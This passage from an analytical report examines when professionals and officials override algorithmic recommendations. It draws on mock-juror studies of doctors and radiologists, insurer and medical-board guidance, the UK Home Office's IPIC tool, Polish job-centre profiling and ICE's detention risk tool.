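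These results count against the prediction that a doctor protects herself by rejecting unusual advice. In both years, a doctor who refused the unusual dose and gave the standard one scored no better than a doctor who followed the AI. However, jurors were not outraged by an override, since even the lowest rating, 3.87, is close to the middle of the scale.

Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors, who stood in for court-appointed experts. The doctors were more lenient overall than the US participants, but they too thought it less reasonable to reject standard advice than to accept it. They considered accepting the unusual dose about as reasonable as accepting the standard one. German laypeople gave more weight to whether the treatment was standard. The doctors all came from university hospitals and may have had less experience of malpractice cases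 than the experts courts usually appoint.

### When the AI finds what a radiologist misses

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and their colleagues ran a related experiment, which *NEJM AI* published in 2025. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that they recruited 1,334 adults in two groups. One group read about a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed, and the other about one who had missed lung cancer.

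The researchers randomly assigned the members of each group to one of five versions. One version did not mention AI. In the others, an AI either found the abnormality or also missed it, and some participants also learned how often the AI made mistakes. Each participant then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows how many sided with the patient.

| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
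|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| It missed the abnormality too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| It missed the abnormality too, and 1% of the scans it calls clear are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| It found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| It found the abnormality, but half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the brain-bleed case, the fall from 56.3% to 50.0% when the AI also missed the bleed could easily be chance, so there is little clear evidence that the AI's mistake protected the radiologist. The AI's correct flag made her mistake look considerably worse, and that rise, from 56.3% to 72.9%, is statistically significant. If a lost verdict cost $1 million, ignoring the correct flag would raise her expected loss at trial from $563,000 to $729,000.

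When participants knew that half of the AI's flags were false alarms, only 48.8% sided with the patient. Bernstein suggested in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* that people often imagine AI is always right, and sympathise more with a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it isn't. Knowing the false-alarm rate had a weaker effect for lung cancer. The effect might also disappear as AI improves, since jurors who heard that 95% of an AI's flags were correct could be harsher on a radiologist who dismissed one, but the researchers did not test a lower false-alarm rate.

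The same team reported in *Nature Health* in March 2026 that the order of the radiologist's work also affects whether people side with the patient. In an early version of the study, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 adults read about a case in which an AI correctly flagged a brain scan but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient received a blood-thinning drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when she had also read it beforehand without the AI.

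A first reading without the AI takes time, which could cancel some of the savings a hospital hoped to get from the software. It may also have a medical benefit, since a mistaken AI can lead radiologists into errors they would not have made alone, as Bernstein told AJMC (2026). Double reading may not reduce liability when the AI misses an abnormality, a case the study did not test, according to a separate AJMC report (2026).

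In both of the team's experiments, the AI was right whenever it disagreed with the radiologist. That is realistic for a lawsuit, since a patient rarely has reason to sue over a false alarm that the radiologist correctly dismissed. It also means the experiments measure O in the override threshold, the harm to the radiologist from overriding a right recommendation, but not F, the harm to her from following a wrong one.

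Baird's comments suggest that F is small. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you," he said in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. If the radiologist instead follows a false alarm, the patient has extra tests and healthcare costs rise for everyone.

Suppose dismissing a real bleed would be 50 times as bad for the radiologist as ordering an unnecessary test. If overriding the AI required no paperwork, the override threshold would be 50/51, so she would have to be about 98% sure that the flag was false before dismissing it. Much of this imbalance would exist without AI. Most patients would also prefer an unnecessary scan to an undetected bleed. Her caution harms patients overall only if false alarms are so common that the extra tests do more harm than the missed bleeds would.

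None of these experiments included a version in which a human colleague gave the correct advice, so participants may have been deferring to the AI, or they may have objected to a doctor ignoring a correct warning from any source. Participants also judged short written stories, whereas real jurors hear rival experts and discuss the case before they decide.

Some doctors worry about the legal risk of disagreeing with AI. Physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a study of AI in psychiatry, were wary of what could happen if their assessment did not match the AI's recommendation. Doctors may still distrust the software. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of 65 radiologists, only two said they trusted a brain-bleed detector when it conflicted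 with their first impression. But the question was about trust, and a radiologist who distrusts a flag may still order another scan to be safe.

### What malpractice insurers do

A malpractice insurer could make overrides expensive by charging more to doctors who disagree with AI, or by refusing to cover them. No insurer appears to do either, or to offer a discount to doctors who follow its recommendations. Insurers have been more concerned with whether to cover AI at all.

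At the end of 2023, malpractice insurers had not revised their policies for AI, according to the law firm Covington's *AI Brings New Insurance Concerns for Healthcare Providers* (2023). In an American Medical Association survey, doctors' main concern about AI tools was whether their malpractice insurance would cover their use. The Doctors Company, the largest physician-owned malpractice insurer in the US, told Medical Economics (2025) that it had no AI exclusion. It would defend a doctor in a claim involving AI and might pay the damages.

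Other kinds of insurance may be moving faster. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) includes a prediction that insurers will rapidly adopt some form of AI exclusion in most lines of coverage. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write standard AI wording for insurers, said interest was high but he did not know how many insurers were using the wording. The law firm Fenwick warns customers renewing policies for 2026 to look for new exclusions, altered definitions and questions about AI on application forms. Neither account is specific to malpractice, so they are better evidence of what malpractice insurers could do than of what they do now.

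If a doctor's malpractice policy covered her own mistakes but excluded the AI's, she might have to pay the damages herself after following a wrong recommendation. That would raise F and make her more willing to override the AI. If the policy also excluded claims that she had ignored an AI, overriding it would be just as risky, and she might prefer not to use the software at all.

Malpractice insurers' advice on AI has so far been largely about consent and records. Deepika Srivastava of The Doctors Company, a malpractice insurer, told Physicians Practice that doctors carry the main legal risk because they make the clinical decision and sign the record. Her first recommendation is to get patients' informed consent when using AI. ProAssurance, another malpractice insurer, advises doctors to obtain and document consent at every visit before they switch on software that listens to the consultation.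 It also warns that in most malpractice cases, lawyers request the data in the electronic medical record. Both companies present these steps as advice, not as conditions of cover.

### Hospital records and alerts

Some hospitals permanently store AI findings with the patient's images, according to *Radiologist burnout*. The data that lawyers request may therefore include those findings. If a radiologist dismisses an AI flag and turns out to be wrong, the patient's lawyer could show the jury what the AI had marked.

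Writing her reason beside the flag would help the radiologist defend herself, but she would need time to do this for every false alarm. Only 12 of 65 radiologists in the brain-bleed survey agreed that false alarms were infrequent enough to be acceptable. A hospital that stores every flag but gives radiologists no time to explain their decisions makes it riskier for them to disagree with the AI.

Hospitals can also decide whether radiologists see the AI's result before or after reading a scan. The *Nature Health* experiment suggests that this choice affects how a jury would judge a radiologist, even if she had no say in it. Hospitals have some reason to choose carefully because, as Srivastava pointed out, they can also be held liable if they fail to vet or oversee the tools they deploy.

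Nurses may have even less freedom to disagree. A hospital might, for example, use AI to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and require nurses to draw blood after each alert unless a doctor cancels it. A nurse who thinks an alert is wrong would have to find a doctor and persuade them to cancel it, which raises the effort of overriding, k. She may also expect most of the blame if the patient does have sepsis. The mock-juror experiments covered only doctors, so they don't measure how much such a rule would affect her.

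### What medical boards ask for

The state boards that license US doctors also care about written reasons. They belong to the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which issues guidance but leaves discipline to the boards. Under its *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), a doctor needs a rationale whether she follows an AI or departs from it, but the requirements for the two cases differ.

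A clinician who follows the AI's recommendation should be prepared to explain why, because following it without a rationale may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. If she departs from it, she should document her rationale and be prepared to defend her decision if the patient does badly. Her reason should generally be that following the AI would not have met the standard of care.

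The policy calls for doctors to record how they used the AI's output, whether or not they followed it. But it asks for a written justification only when they depart from the recommendation, and it limits what that justification should be. Suppose two drugs are both acceptable treatments, and a doctor prefers the one the AI did not recommend. Following the AI would have met the standard of care, so on a strict reading she lacks the kind of reason the policy expects, though the word "generally" in the policy gives her some leeway.

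State medical boards can discipline a doctor for poor records alone. They based 6% of their disciplinary actions between 2015 and 2019 on inadequate records.

The policy also discourages doctors from agreeing with an AI too readily, because it treats a failure to apply human judgement to the AI's output as a violation of professional duty. Even if the software is too complex for anyone to trace its reasoning, the doctor must offer a reasonable interpretation of its output and explain why following or ignoring it met the standard of care. How much this offsets the pressure to agree depends on whether boards ever question doctors who followed an AI when nothing went wrong.

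In 2026, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) set up a workgroup to write a report and draft recommendations or model guidelines for state boards. According to *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*, the group will focus mainly on AI that performs clinical functions with little or no direct supervision by a doctor. It will also consider documentation and standards of care, so it could revisit what boards expect from doctors who disagree with an AI.

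In April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board called on the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to suspend a pilot in which AI renews prescriptions. The office was still going ahead with the pilot at the end of July, according to a letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards from the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) and ten other organisations. They wrote that in several such pilots, doctors review only an initial set of cases before the AI begins to act independently. The signatories want state boards to oppose these systems, so their letter gives one side of the dispute.

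The Utah board was defending doctors' role against an AI and was not punishing doctors who disagreed with one. Its objection could not stop the pilot because another state agency was running it.

Public Citizen and the other signatories also asked boards to require records of when clinicians intervene, override an AI or reject its output. Like FSMB's policy, this would add to clinicians' paperwork, but it would let a board see how often clinicians disagree with the AI and, if the board followed up on the patients, how often the clinicians were right.

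## Officials who must justify disagreement: UK immigration enforcement and Polish job centres

Under the guidance for US medical boards, a doctor has to write a justification when she departs from an AI's recommendation, but not when she follows it. A government office can build a similar rule into its software, so that an official who disagrees with the AI cannot close a case without explaining why. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, has done this in a mild form. In Poland, job centres used a scoring tool that sorted unemployed people into three groups and limited the help each group could get.

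### What the British official sees

Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) is a Home Office tool that recommends which people immigration staff should consider next, and for what action. The staff have far more cases than they can handle at once. The chief inspector of borders, Tuckett (2026), reports in *An inspection of Home Office management of contact with migrants* that in August 2024 the department's enforcement arm knew of 412,191 people with no immigration status and could potentially act against 210,265 of them.

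The Home Office described IPIC to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection and freedom of information, as a set of rules that Home Office staff wrote. IPIC does not learn from data. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) records that each rule includes or excludes people who meet certain conditions. Managers can narrow the results further, and the tool then lists them in order of priority. The full criteria are secret, but Tuckett names three factors that one team can use: the risk that a person will cause harm, whether the Home Office can remove them from the country, and any outstanding barriers.

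The best evidence of what officials see on screen is the Home Office's *IPIC* (2023), a redacted training guide for staff who manage reporting centres, where people without permission to stay must regularly check in. The guide is among the documents published with Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, which the campaign group filed with the ICO on 18 August 2025. An official picks a region, a type of action and a range of reporting dates, and can filter by nationality. The IPIC tool then lists the recommended cases, with each person's gender and nationality, and staff work from the top.

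When an official opens a case, they see the person's details and three buttons: accept, reject and place on hold. Before choosing one, they must read the data in IPIC and check the person's records in the Home Office's main casework systems, especially colleagues' notes.

### What it takes to reject a recommendation

An official accepts a recommendation by clicking "accept" and then "confirm", without giving a reason. To reject one, she must tick at least one reason from a list. If no listed reason fits, she must select "reason not listed" and explain herself in writing. Otherwise the written explanation is optional, though the Home Office calls it desirable. Placing a case on hold works in much the same way.

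Officials therefore have to give reasons only when they reject a recommendation, but this requirement is less demanding than having to write an explanation for every rejection. Accepting also creates work, because the official must then book the action in Atlas, the main casework system.

The extra effort of rejecting, k, is small. If a wrong acceptance and a wrong rejection are equally bad for the official (O = F = 1) and ticking a box to reject makes k 0.02, the override threshold is 1.02/2, or 51%. If booking the action takes longer than ticking the box, k is negative. At k = −0.1, the threshold falls to 45%, and a tired official has a slight reason to reject.

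The larger burden is probably finding a reason to tick. The guide requires officials to check the casework system whether they accept or reject a recommendation, but an official who skips the check can still accept without giving a reason. If a proper check took ten minutes, forty recommendations would take six hours and forty minutes. An official with three hours for the list would have to skip some checks, and accepting would be easier in the cases she had not read.

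Atlas makes the checks slower. Staff from several teams called it "awkward", "useless" and "cumbersome" in interviews for *An inspection of overstayers* (Tuckett, 2026), a separate inspection of how the Home Office deals with people who outstay their visas. Staff had to click through several pages to find a visa's dates, and cases involving long immigration histories took the longest. The complaints came from visa and enforcement staff in general, so they don't measure how long IPIC's users spend on a case.

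The records also contain enough mistakes to make the checks worthwhile. When inspectors examined a sample of 95 cases for the report on contact with migrants, a quarter of those recorded as being on immigration bail were not. (People on immigration bail are those the Home Office could detain but has released on conditions, such as regular reporting.) In another Home Office trial, staff contacted 500 people who might have overstayed and learned that a quarter of them had already left the country.

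Officials sometimes know that a record is wrong but cannot correct it. The Tuckett report on overstayers describes an international figure who had visited the UK and later appeared in news broadcasts from abroad. Staff knew that this person had left, but they could not close the case because the Home Office had no travel record to confirm the departure. Its systems still list the visitor as a probable overstayer. The case involved a different system from IPIC, and a rule about evidence made k effectively infinite for the staff.

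### The Home Office's defence

The Home Office says that IPIC only makes recommendations, that a person reviews each one before any decision affecting a migrant, and that accepting one does not by itself trigger any action. It says it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for how many they accept or reject. If so, IPIC's users are freer than the naviHealth case managers, whose employer measured how far they departed from an algorithm. The Home Office also checks a random sample of data from its rules once a year.

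The ICO accepted this account in November 2024, but it was ruling on a freedom-of-information request. It had to decide whether the Home Office could withhold parts of the guides and a privacy assessment, and it agreed that publishing them could help people evade immigration controls. The requester had argued that knowing what the tool recommends would not reveal how it reaches a recommendation. The ICO read the documents and the Home Office's explanations. Its ruling does not include a count of rejected recommendations or any indication that anyone watched officials use the tool.

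Privacy International's complaint to the ICO is instead about whether the Home Office may lawfully process migrants' personal data in this way. It also covers a second tool, which the Home Office uses in electronic monitoring. According to Computer Weekly, the complaint could lead to a ban on unlawful use of the algorithms.

The Home Office, when asked, said that staff did not use IPIC's rules in decisions about bail conditions. But Tuckett's report on contact with migrants describes a team that used IPIC to find people who might be suitable for digital reporting, which is a bail condition. People on digital reporting regularly confirm by text message or email that they know the terms of their bail. The report was published in June 2026, from an inspection that ended in early 2025.

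Both accounts can be true if IPIC selects the people whom staff consider and staff then choose the condition. But the selection matters too. If the rules return 500 cases and a team can review 100 in a week, the order of the list determines which 400 wait, even if the team rejects half of the cases it reviews. This is agenda control, and it may benefit people near the bottom of the list, since the action in question is often unwelcome.

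The figures for digital reporting are the closest to a public rejection rate. In 2024 the team referred 462 people itself, and colleagues assessing the referrals rejected 152 (33%). They rejected 30% of the 22,680 referrals from elsewhere in the Home Office. These staff had some reason to accept referrals, because the team hoped to have 40,000 to 50,000 people reporting digitally by the end of 2025, up from about 19,000 in December 2024.

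This suggests that Home Office staff will turn down cases that a tool has helped to select. However, the assessors were rejecting colleagues' referrals at a later stage, and the figures do not include cases that the team rejected on the IPIC screen. Their common reasons were also easy to check, such as a missing phone number or a relative's email address. An official who thinks that someone is too ill for enforcement action has to make a harder judgement, and may have less evidence to support it.

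### How Polish job centres scored the unemployed

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people by what the government called their "employment potential". Staff interviewed each person at a computer, and a software tool combined the answers with demographic information. The tool gave each entry between 0 and 8 points and used the result to assign the person one of three profiles, according to GISWatch, a series of civil-society reports on technology and rights. The profile determined which kinds of help the person could apply for.

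The interview supplied 15 pieces of information. Its questions sounded open, but staff had to choose the answers from fixed lists, such as 22 options for the main obstacle to returning to work. An article published by HIIG, a Berlin research institute, reported that 2% of unemployed people were in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III.

People assigned to the third profile had less chance of receiving help, and single mothers, people with disabilities and people in rural areas were more likely to be assigned to it, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. A tool meant to match people with suitable help could therefore keep help from those who had the most trouble finding work. A government might argue that limited money should go where it is most likely to lead to a job, but that is a choice about who deserves help, even though a points total makes it look like a measurement.

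*What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, a study of the tool's design, makes the related argument that the scoring system is a way for the state to make people measurable and govern them from a distance. For a clerk, this means the ministry has already decided which facts count. Someone might be out of work both because she cares for a disabled parent and because the last bus leaves at four. If the clerk has to pick one main obstacle, the points depend on that choice, and the rest of the conversation does not affect the score.

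People also had few ways to hold a clerk responsible for a wrong profile. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska write in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that the tool deprived people of a right of appeal, although AlgorithmWatch reports that many complained under administrative law anyway. When people can't appeal, a clerk risks little by following a wrong score, so F is close to zero, as it was for the loan officer.

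The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, collected statistics from 100 job centres and interviewed officials and unemployed people. It called for a right of appeal and for legislation to replace internal rules. Poland's Human Rights Commissioner challenged the system in the Constitutional Court, arguing mainly that parliament, not the government, should have decided which data the tool could use.

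In the government's evaluation, 44% of job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. The government decided to scrap it, and job centres stopped using it in 2019. The Commissioner's main argument would have applied even to an accurate tool used by attentive clerks, so we cannot infer from the end of profiling how much control the clerks had.

### Why officials might almost never override a tool

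Suppose a job centre uses a similar tool, and a clerk may change the computed profile if she records a reason. In a year the tool profiles 1,000 people and the clerks change five of the profiles, an override rate of 0.5%. This low rate has at least four possible explanations, which have very different implications for the people profiled.

**The scores may have been right.** Five overrides could mean that the tool made only five mistakes and the clerks corrected them all, but if it made 100, at least 95 people were left with the wrong profile. If e is the share of profiles that are wrong and r is the override rate, clerks corrected at most r/e of the errors. The override rate therefore means little without an estimate of e.

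That estimate is difficult for outsiders to make. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?"), point out that because access to algorithms is restricted, it is often unknown whether the statistical models behind them were sound or used reliable data. Checking the scores against who later finds work can also mislead. If a low score keeps someone off a training course and she then stays unemployed, the score will seem to have been right, even if the course would have got her a job.

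A better check is for experienced advisers to reassess a random sample of unchanged profiles without seeing the scores. If they disagreed with 20 out of 200, the estimated error rate would be 10%, plus or minus about four percentage points. Advisers also make mistakes, so two of them should assess each person separately to show how often they disagree with each other.

**The clerks may have had too little time.** A clerk with fifteen minutes per person may spend all of it on the interview and never consider whether the profile makes sense. Records of the time spent on each file would help, but a short time could also mean that the case was easy. Giving some randomly chosen clerks fewer cases would be more informative. If lack of time was the problem, these clerks should change more profiles, and a blind reassessment should find that most of the changes were improvements.

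**The clerks may have feared their supervisors.** A clerk may notice a mistake and have time to correct it, but expect trouble if she does. Researchers could test for this by asking clerks to choose a profile before they see the computed one, and keeping those answers from management. If the clerks privately disagreed with the tool about 80 people but changed only five profiles, they left at least 75 profiles in place despite disagreeing with them.

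That gap alone would not prove fear, because a clerk might also have changed her mind on seeing the score or wanted to avoid writing a reason. To test these explanations separately, the job centre could make the written reason optional in some offices, and in others keep it but stop supervisors from seeing which clerk made the change. Overrides should rise in the first group if clerks dislike the paperwork, and in the second if they are afraid. Appraisals and disciplinary records would also show whether clerks had anything to fear. Interviews can help identify what to test, but a clerk may find it easier to blame her workload than to admit that she was scared or had stopped paying attention.

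**The clerks changed the answers.** A clerk who knows roughly how the points work can get the profile she wants by choosing a different "main obstacle", so she doesn't need to override the tool. The low override rate is then misleading, because the clerk has kept real authority over the outcome even though the records make it look as if the tool decided it.

An unemployed person might be grateful for this, but the clerk could just as easily steer someone she dislikes into the worst profile without anyone seeing her reason. False answers would also spoil the data if the government later used them to improve the tool.

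Clerks who change answers can leave a pattern in the scores. Suppose 50 points or more puts a person in the profile with the least help, and about 100 people would normally get each score near that boundary. If 150 people scored 49 and only 50 scored 50, clerks were probably choosing answers to keep people below 50. Some scores may be more common because of how the points add up, so an investigator should compare offices, or compare the system's first months with later ones, when clerks had learned how it worked. Logs of answers that clerks altered after seeing a result would be stronger evidence, as would repeat interviews by someone from another office.

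| Explanation | What a blind reassessment of unchanged profiles would find | What should raise the override rate |
|---|---|---|
| The scores were right | Few wrong profiles | Very little, since there is little to correct |
| The clerks had no time | Many wrong profiles | Fewer cases per clerk |
| The clerks feared their supervisors | Many wrong profiles, some of which the clerks had noticed | Keeping clerks' names from supervisors |
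| The clerks changed the answers | Few wrong profiles, but many inaccurate answers | An easier way to change a profile openly |

The explanations can also all be true at once. A clerk might accept most scores because she is busy, leave a few bad ones alone because her supervisor is watching, and change an answer for someone whose situation upsets her. In the government's evaluation of the Polish system, many job centres considered profiling useless, which is some evidence against the idea that everyone trusted the scores. But "useless" could mean that the profiles were wrong, or that they were right and told staff nothing new.

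The Home Office already has some of the data needed for such tests on IPIC. The tool keeps accepted, rejected and held cases in separate lists, and officials must give a reason whenever they reject a recommendation. The department could publish the number of cases in each list by region and type of action, and have other staff reassess a sample of the accepted cases without telling them what IPIC had recommended.

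Counts from the software would still miss some disagreement. Staff who decide visa applications told inspectors that they ignored an Atlas flag for possible overstayers because it could wrongly mark people who had a legal right to stay while they waited for a decision. Staff did not have to press a button to reject the flag, so an override rate based on recorded rejections would not include these cases.

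## An option removed from the menu: the US detention tool that stopped recommending release

British officials who use IPIC can reject its recommendations. Officers at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) can also reject those of the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA), a scoring tool that helps them decide whether to detain people during deportation proceedings. But ICE stopped the tool from recommending bond in 2015 and release in 2017.

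### How the tool reaches a recommendation

US law requires ICE to detain some immigrants, such as those with certain criminal convictions. ICE can choose whether to detain many others, release them on a bond of at least $1,500, or release them on conditions without a bond. To be released, a person must satisfy an officer that they are not dangerous and will attend future hearings. ICE decides within 48 hours of the arrest. Anyone it detains can ask an immigration judge to reconsider, but may wait weeks or months for the hearing.

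ICE introduced the RCA nationally in January 2013. *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) describes how an officer interviews the person and the tool combines the answers with criminal and immigration records. The tool then calculates two scores. One measures danger to the public, based on criminal history. The other measures flight risk, based at first on factors such as family ties, a stable address and years in the country. The tool converts each score into a low, medium or high rating and looks up the recommendation for that pair of ratings.

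The RCA could originally recommend detaining a person without bond, detaining them but offering bond, releasing them, or leaving the decision to a supervisor. The officer records whether she agrees and must give reasons if she does not. A supervisor then makes the final decision, whatever the tool recommended.

### How bond and release disappeared

In November 2014 the Obama administration told ICE to concentrate on "felons, not families" and on recent arrivals. ICE rewrote the RCA in February 2015 to match these priorities. Recent arrivals could no longer get a low flight-risk rating, and drug possession now counted as a medium danger instead of a low one. The tool stopped recommending bond for anyone and recommended release only for people it rated low on both flight risk and danger.

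In January 2017 President Trump ordered an end to "catch and release", the practice of freeing immigrants until their hearings. ICE removed the release recommendation that June. Reuters reported the change a year later, and Above the Law (2018) reports that an ICE spokesman confirmed it and said staff could override the tool. In a statement carried by Defense One (2018), the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, said it had removed "release" to bring ICE's processes into line with the president's order.

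The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) sued to obtain the records of ICE's New York office. Koulish and Evans used them to compare the tool's recommendations with supervisors' final decisions for people whom ICE was free to release:

| Year | Tool recommended release | ICE released | Tool recommended bond | ICE set bond | Detained without bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 61 | 960 | 1,341 | 1,112 | 60% |
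| 2014 | 292 | 1,025 | 580 | 559 | 60% |
| 2015 | 80 | 116 | 26 | 45 | 92% |
| 2016 | 83 | 84 | 0 | 1 | 94% |
| 2017 | 148 | 73 | 0 | 4 | 97% |
| 2018 | 0 | 51 | 0 | 1 | 98% |
| 2019 (part) | 5 | 37 | 0 | 1 | 98% |

### What happened to people rated low-risk

David Hausman, a political scientist, analysed the same records for a lawsuit against ICE. Between January 2013 and 5 June 2017, the New York office released 348 (40%) of the 874 people whom the tool rated low for both danger and flight risk, and set bond for another 61 (7%). From 6 June 2017 to September 2019, it released 9 (3%) of 322 such people and set bond for 3 (1%).

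A low-risk person's chance of release or bond therefore fell from 47% to about 4%. NYCLU's *Jose L. Velesaca v. Decker et al* reports a drop from 47% to 3%, but it seems to include bond only in the first figure.

Much of the rise in detention without bond among low-risk people came before June 2017, while the tool could still recommend release. According to Koulish and Evans' yearly figures, ICE detained 35% of low-risk people without bond in 2014, 76% in 2015, 61% in 2016, 86% in 2017 and 96% in 2018. The 2015 revision had made a low rating harder to get, so the people who still got one should have been easier to release than before.

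This is the clearest example so far of a confined choice, because officers could still release people but the tool could no longer recommend it. Until June 2017, an officer who wanted to detain a low-risk person usually had to disagree with the tool and explain why. After that, officers had to explain any decision to release someone, unless the tool had left the decision to a supervisor.

The override threshold shows how much this reversal could matter. Suppose an officer counts a wrong detention as a loss of 1 and having to give reasons for an override as a loss of 0.2. A wrong release is a loss of 3 if the tool advised detention, but only 1.5 if it advised release, because she can point to its advice. Under the old version, she would overrule a release recommendation if she were more than 1.2/2.5, or 48%, sure that it was wrong, so she would release anyone she thought at least 52% likely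 to be safe. Under the new version, she would overrule a detention recommendation only if she were more than 3.2/4, or 80%, sure that the person was safe. She would therefore detain someone she considered 70% likely to be safe, whom she would have released under the old version.

### Velesaca v. Decker

In February 2020, NYCLU and The Bronx Defenders, a public defender organisation, sued ICE on behalf of Jose Velesaca and other people it had detained in New York. They alleged that ICE's New York office had an unannounced policy of releasing almost nobody. They also alleged that immigration judges granted bond to about 40% of the people ICE detained once their cases were heard, which would mean that ICE was jailing many people unnecessarily. Velesaca had two drink-driving convictions, and a judge refused him bond. The lawsuit asked for ICE to consider each person individually, which would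 not have guaranteed his release.

ICE denied that the policy existed. Its lawyers argued that a supervisor made each final decision after using the tool, which left authority "squarely in the hands of ICE personnel". They also pointed out that 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests in the 2019 fiscal year involved people with criminal convictions or pending charges.

Judge Hellerstein replied in *Opinion & Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2020) that ICE had not shown any sharp rise in that proportion around 2017, and that the evidence showed more arrests of people without criminal records. A change in who was arrested would also not easily explain why releases fell among people whom ICE's own tool rated low-risk. He found that the plaintiffs would probably prove that the policy existed, and ordered the office not to apply stricter standards for release than it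 had used before 6 June 2017.

His order did not mention the tool. The plaintiffs returned to court in December 2020. According to the ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*, an ICE official had revealed that the agency was still using the altered version.

The parties settled in March 2022, with ICE admitting nothing. The *Stipulation and Order of Dismissal and Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2022) required the New York office to consider each person individually, train its officers and fill in a worksheet for every decision, including decisions to detain. The office also had to tell officers that the RCA could now recommend only detention or referral to a supervisor, that release and bond were "always available on a case-by-case basis", and that the tool did not make the final decision. The settlement did not require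 ICE to restore the missing recommendations.

The settlement came close to testing whether releases had fallen because officers forgot they could release people or were put off by the paperwork. It addressed both problems, and releases did not recover. Between March 2022 and February 2025, the office released people in 0.8% of cases and set bond in 0.4%, according to Newsday.

Most of that period fell under President Biden, so a change of president did not restore releases either. This may be partly because ICE was arresting people who were harder to release. A memo from early in his administration made public safety the main consideration in deciding whom to arrest (The Marshall Project, 2025). But the plaintiffs' March 2025 motion reported only one release and no bonds since January 2024 (Immigration Policy Tracking Project), and it is hard to believe that nobody else qualified.

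On 7 August 2025 Hellerstein ruled that ICE was breaching the settlement and ordered it to agree on a compliance plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers. He also extended the monitoring by a day for every day that ICE failed to comply, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*. Anne Venhuizen, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, told City Limits it was unclear what compliance would look like. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*, which has a copy of the court docket from July 2026, lists the case as ongoing.

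### Did officials capture the tool?

Koulish and Evans argue that the officers trained the software, rather than losing a decision to it. ICE judged how well the RCA worked partly by how often supervisors overrode it, so its designers had a reason to make its recommendations match the supervisors' decisions. Among people rated a low danger to the public, the New York supervisors' override rate rose from about 15% in February 2017 to almost 40% in May, as they detained people whom the tool recommended releasing. In June ICE removed the release recommendation, and the override rate quickly dropped.

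This case adds a fifth explanation for a low override rate, besides the four that could apply in a job centre. The people who run a tool may have changed it to match what its users were already doing.

The yearly figures also suggest that a missing recommendation did not by itself prevent a release. In 2013 the tool recommended releasing only 61 people, but ICE released 960, so it released at least 899 without a recommendation. In 2018 the tool left 440 cases to supervisors. Even if every release and bond that year came from this group, supervisors detained at least 388 of the 440 (88%) without a recommendation to detain them.

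ICE could also release people when it had a practical reason. Axios' *Trump's ICE frees hundreds of immigrants under "catch and release"* (2025) reports that the agency freed 461 people nationally in the first weeks of Trump's second term, partly because it was short of detention space. And it could restrict releases without changing any software. In July 2025 it issued a memo that reinterpreted its legal powers and ended bond hearings for many immigrants. The following month, a New York immigration judge set the minimum bond of $1,500 for a Colombian grocery worker with no criminal record. Documented's *ICE Uses Obscure 9/11 Rule to Keep Immigrants Detained* (2025) describes how ICE blocked his release within hours by invoking a national-security regulation.

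The history of bond fits this explanation less well. In 2014 the tool recommended bond for 580 people in New York and supervisors set it for 559. In 2016 it recommended bond for nobody, and supervisors set it once. There is no sign that supervisors resisted bond beforehand, as they resisted release in early 2017, so the tool may have had more influence of its own here. However, the revision that removed bond also introduced the new enforcement priorities, and the office handled about half as many of these cases in 2015 as in 2014, probably with a different mix of people. Yearly totals are not enough to separate these effects. A better test would have been to remove the bond recommendation in some offices before others.

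Politics was probably the main cause of the low release rate after 2017. An elected president set the policy, his officials wrote it into the tool, and many supervisors had begun to follow it before the tool changed. The New York office still fits the definition of institutional capture by AI recommendations, since its officers rarely chose anything the tool could not recommend. But the officials who decided what it could recommend held the real authority. The case is therefore weak evidence that AI takes control of institutions from the people who run them, and much better evidence that those people can use a tool to carry out their policy while making it look like neutral advice.

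### What the software added

Even if ICE's leaders could have ordered officers to detain nearly everyone, changing the tool made the policy easier to apply evenly. ICE offices across the country use the RCA, so a single edit changed its advice on low-risk people in all of them. A memo would have depended on hundreds of supervisors reading it and interpreting it the same way. However, the detailed figures come only from New York, so they cannot show how uniform the result was nationally.

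The June 2017 change was also hard to notice. The public learned of it only when Reuters reported it a year later. A detained person would have had little reason to suspect that the tool could no longer recommend release. A "detain" recommendation looks like a judgement about the person, even if the lowest possible scores would not have led to "release".

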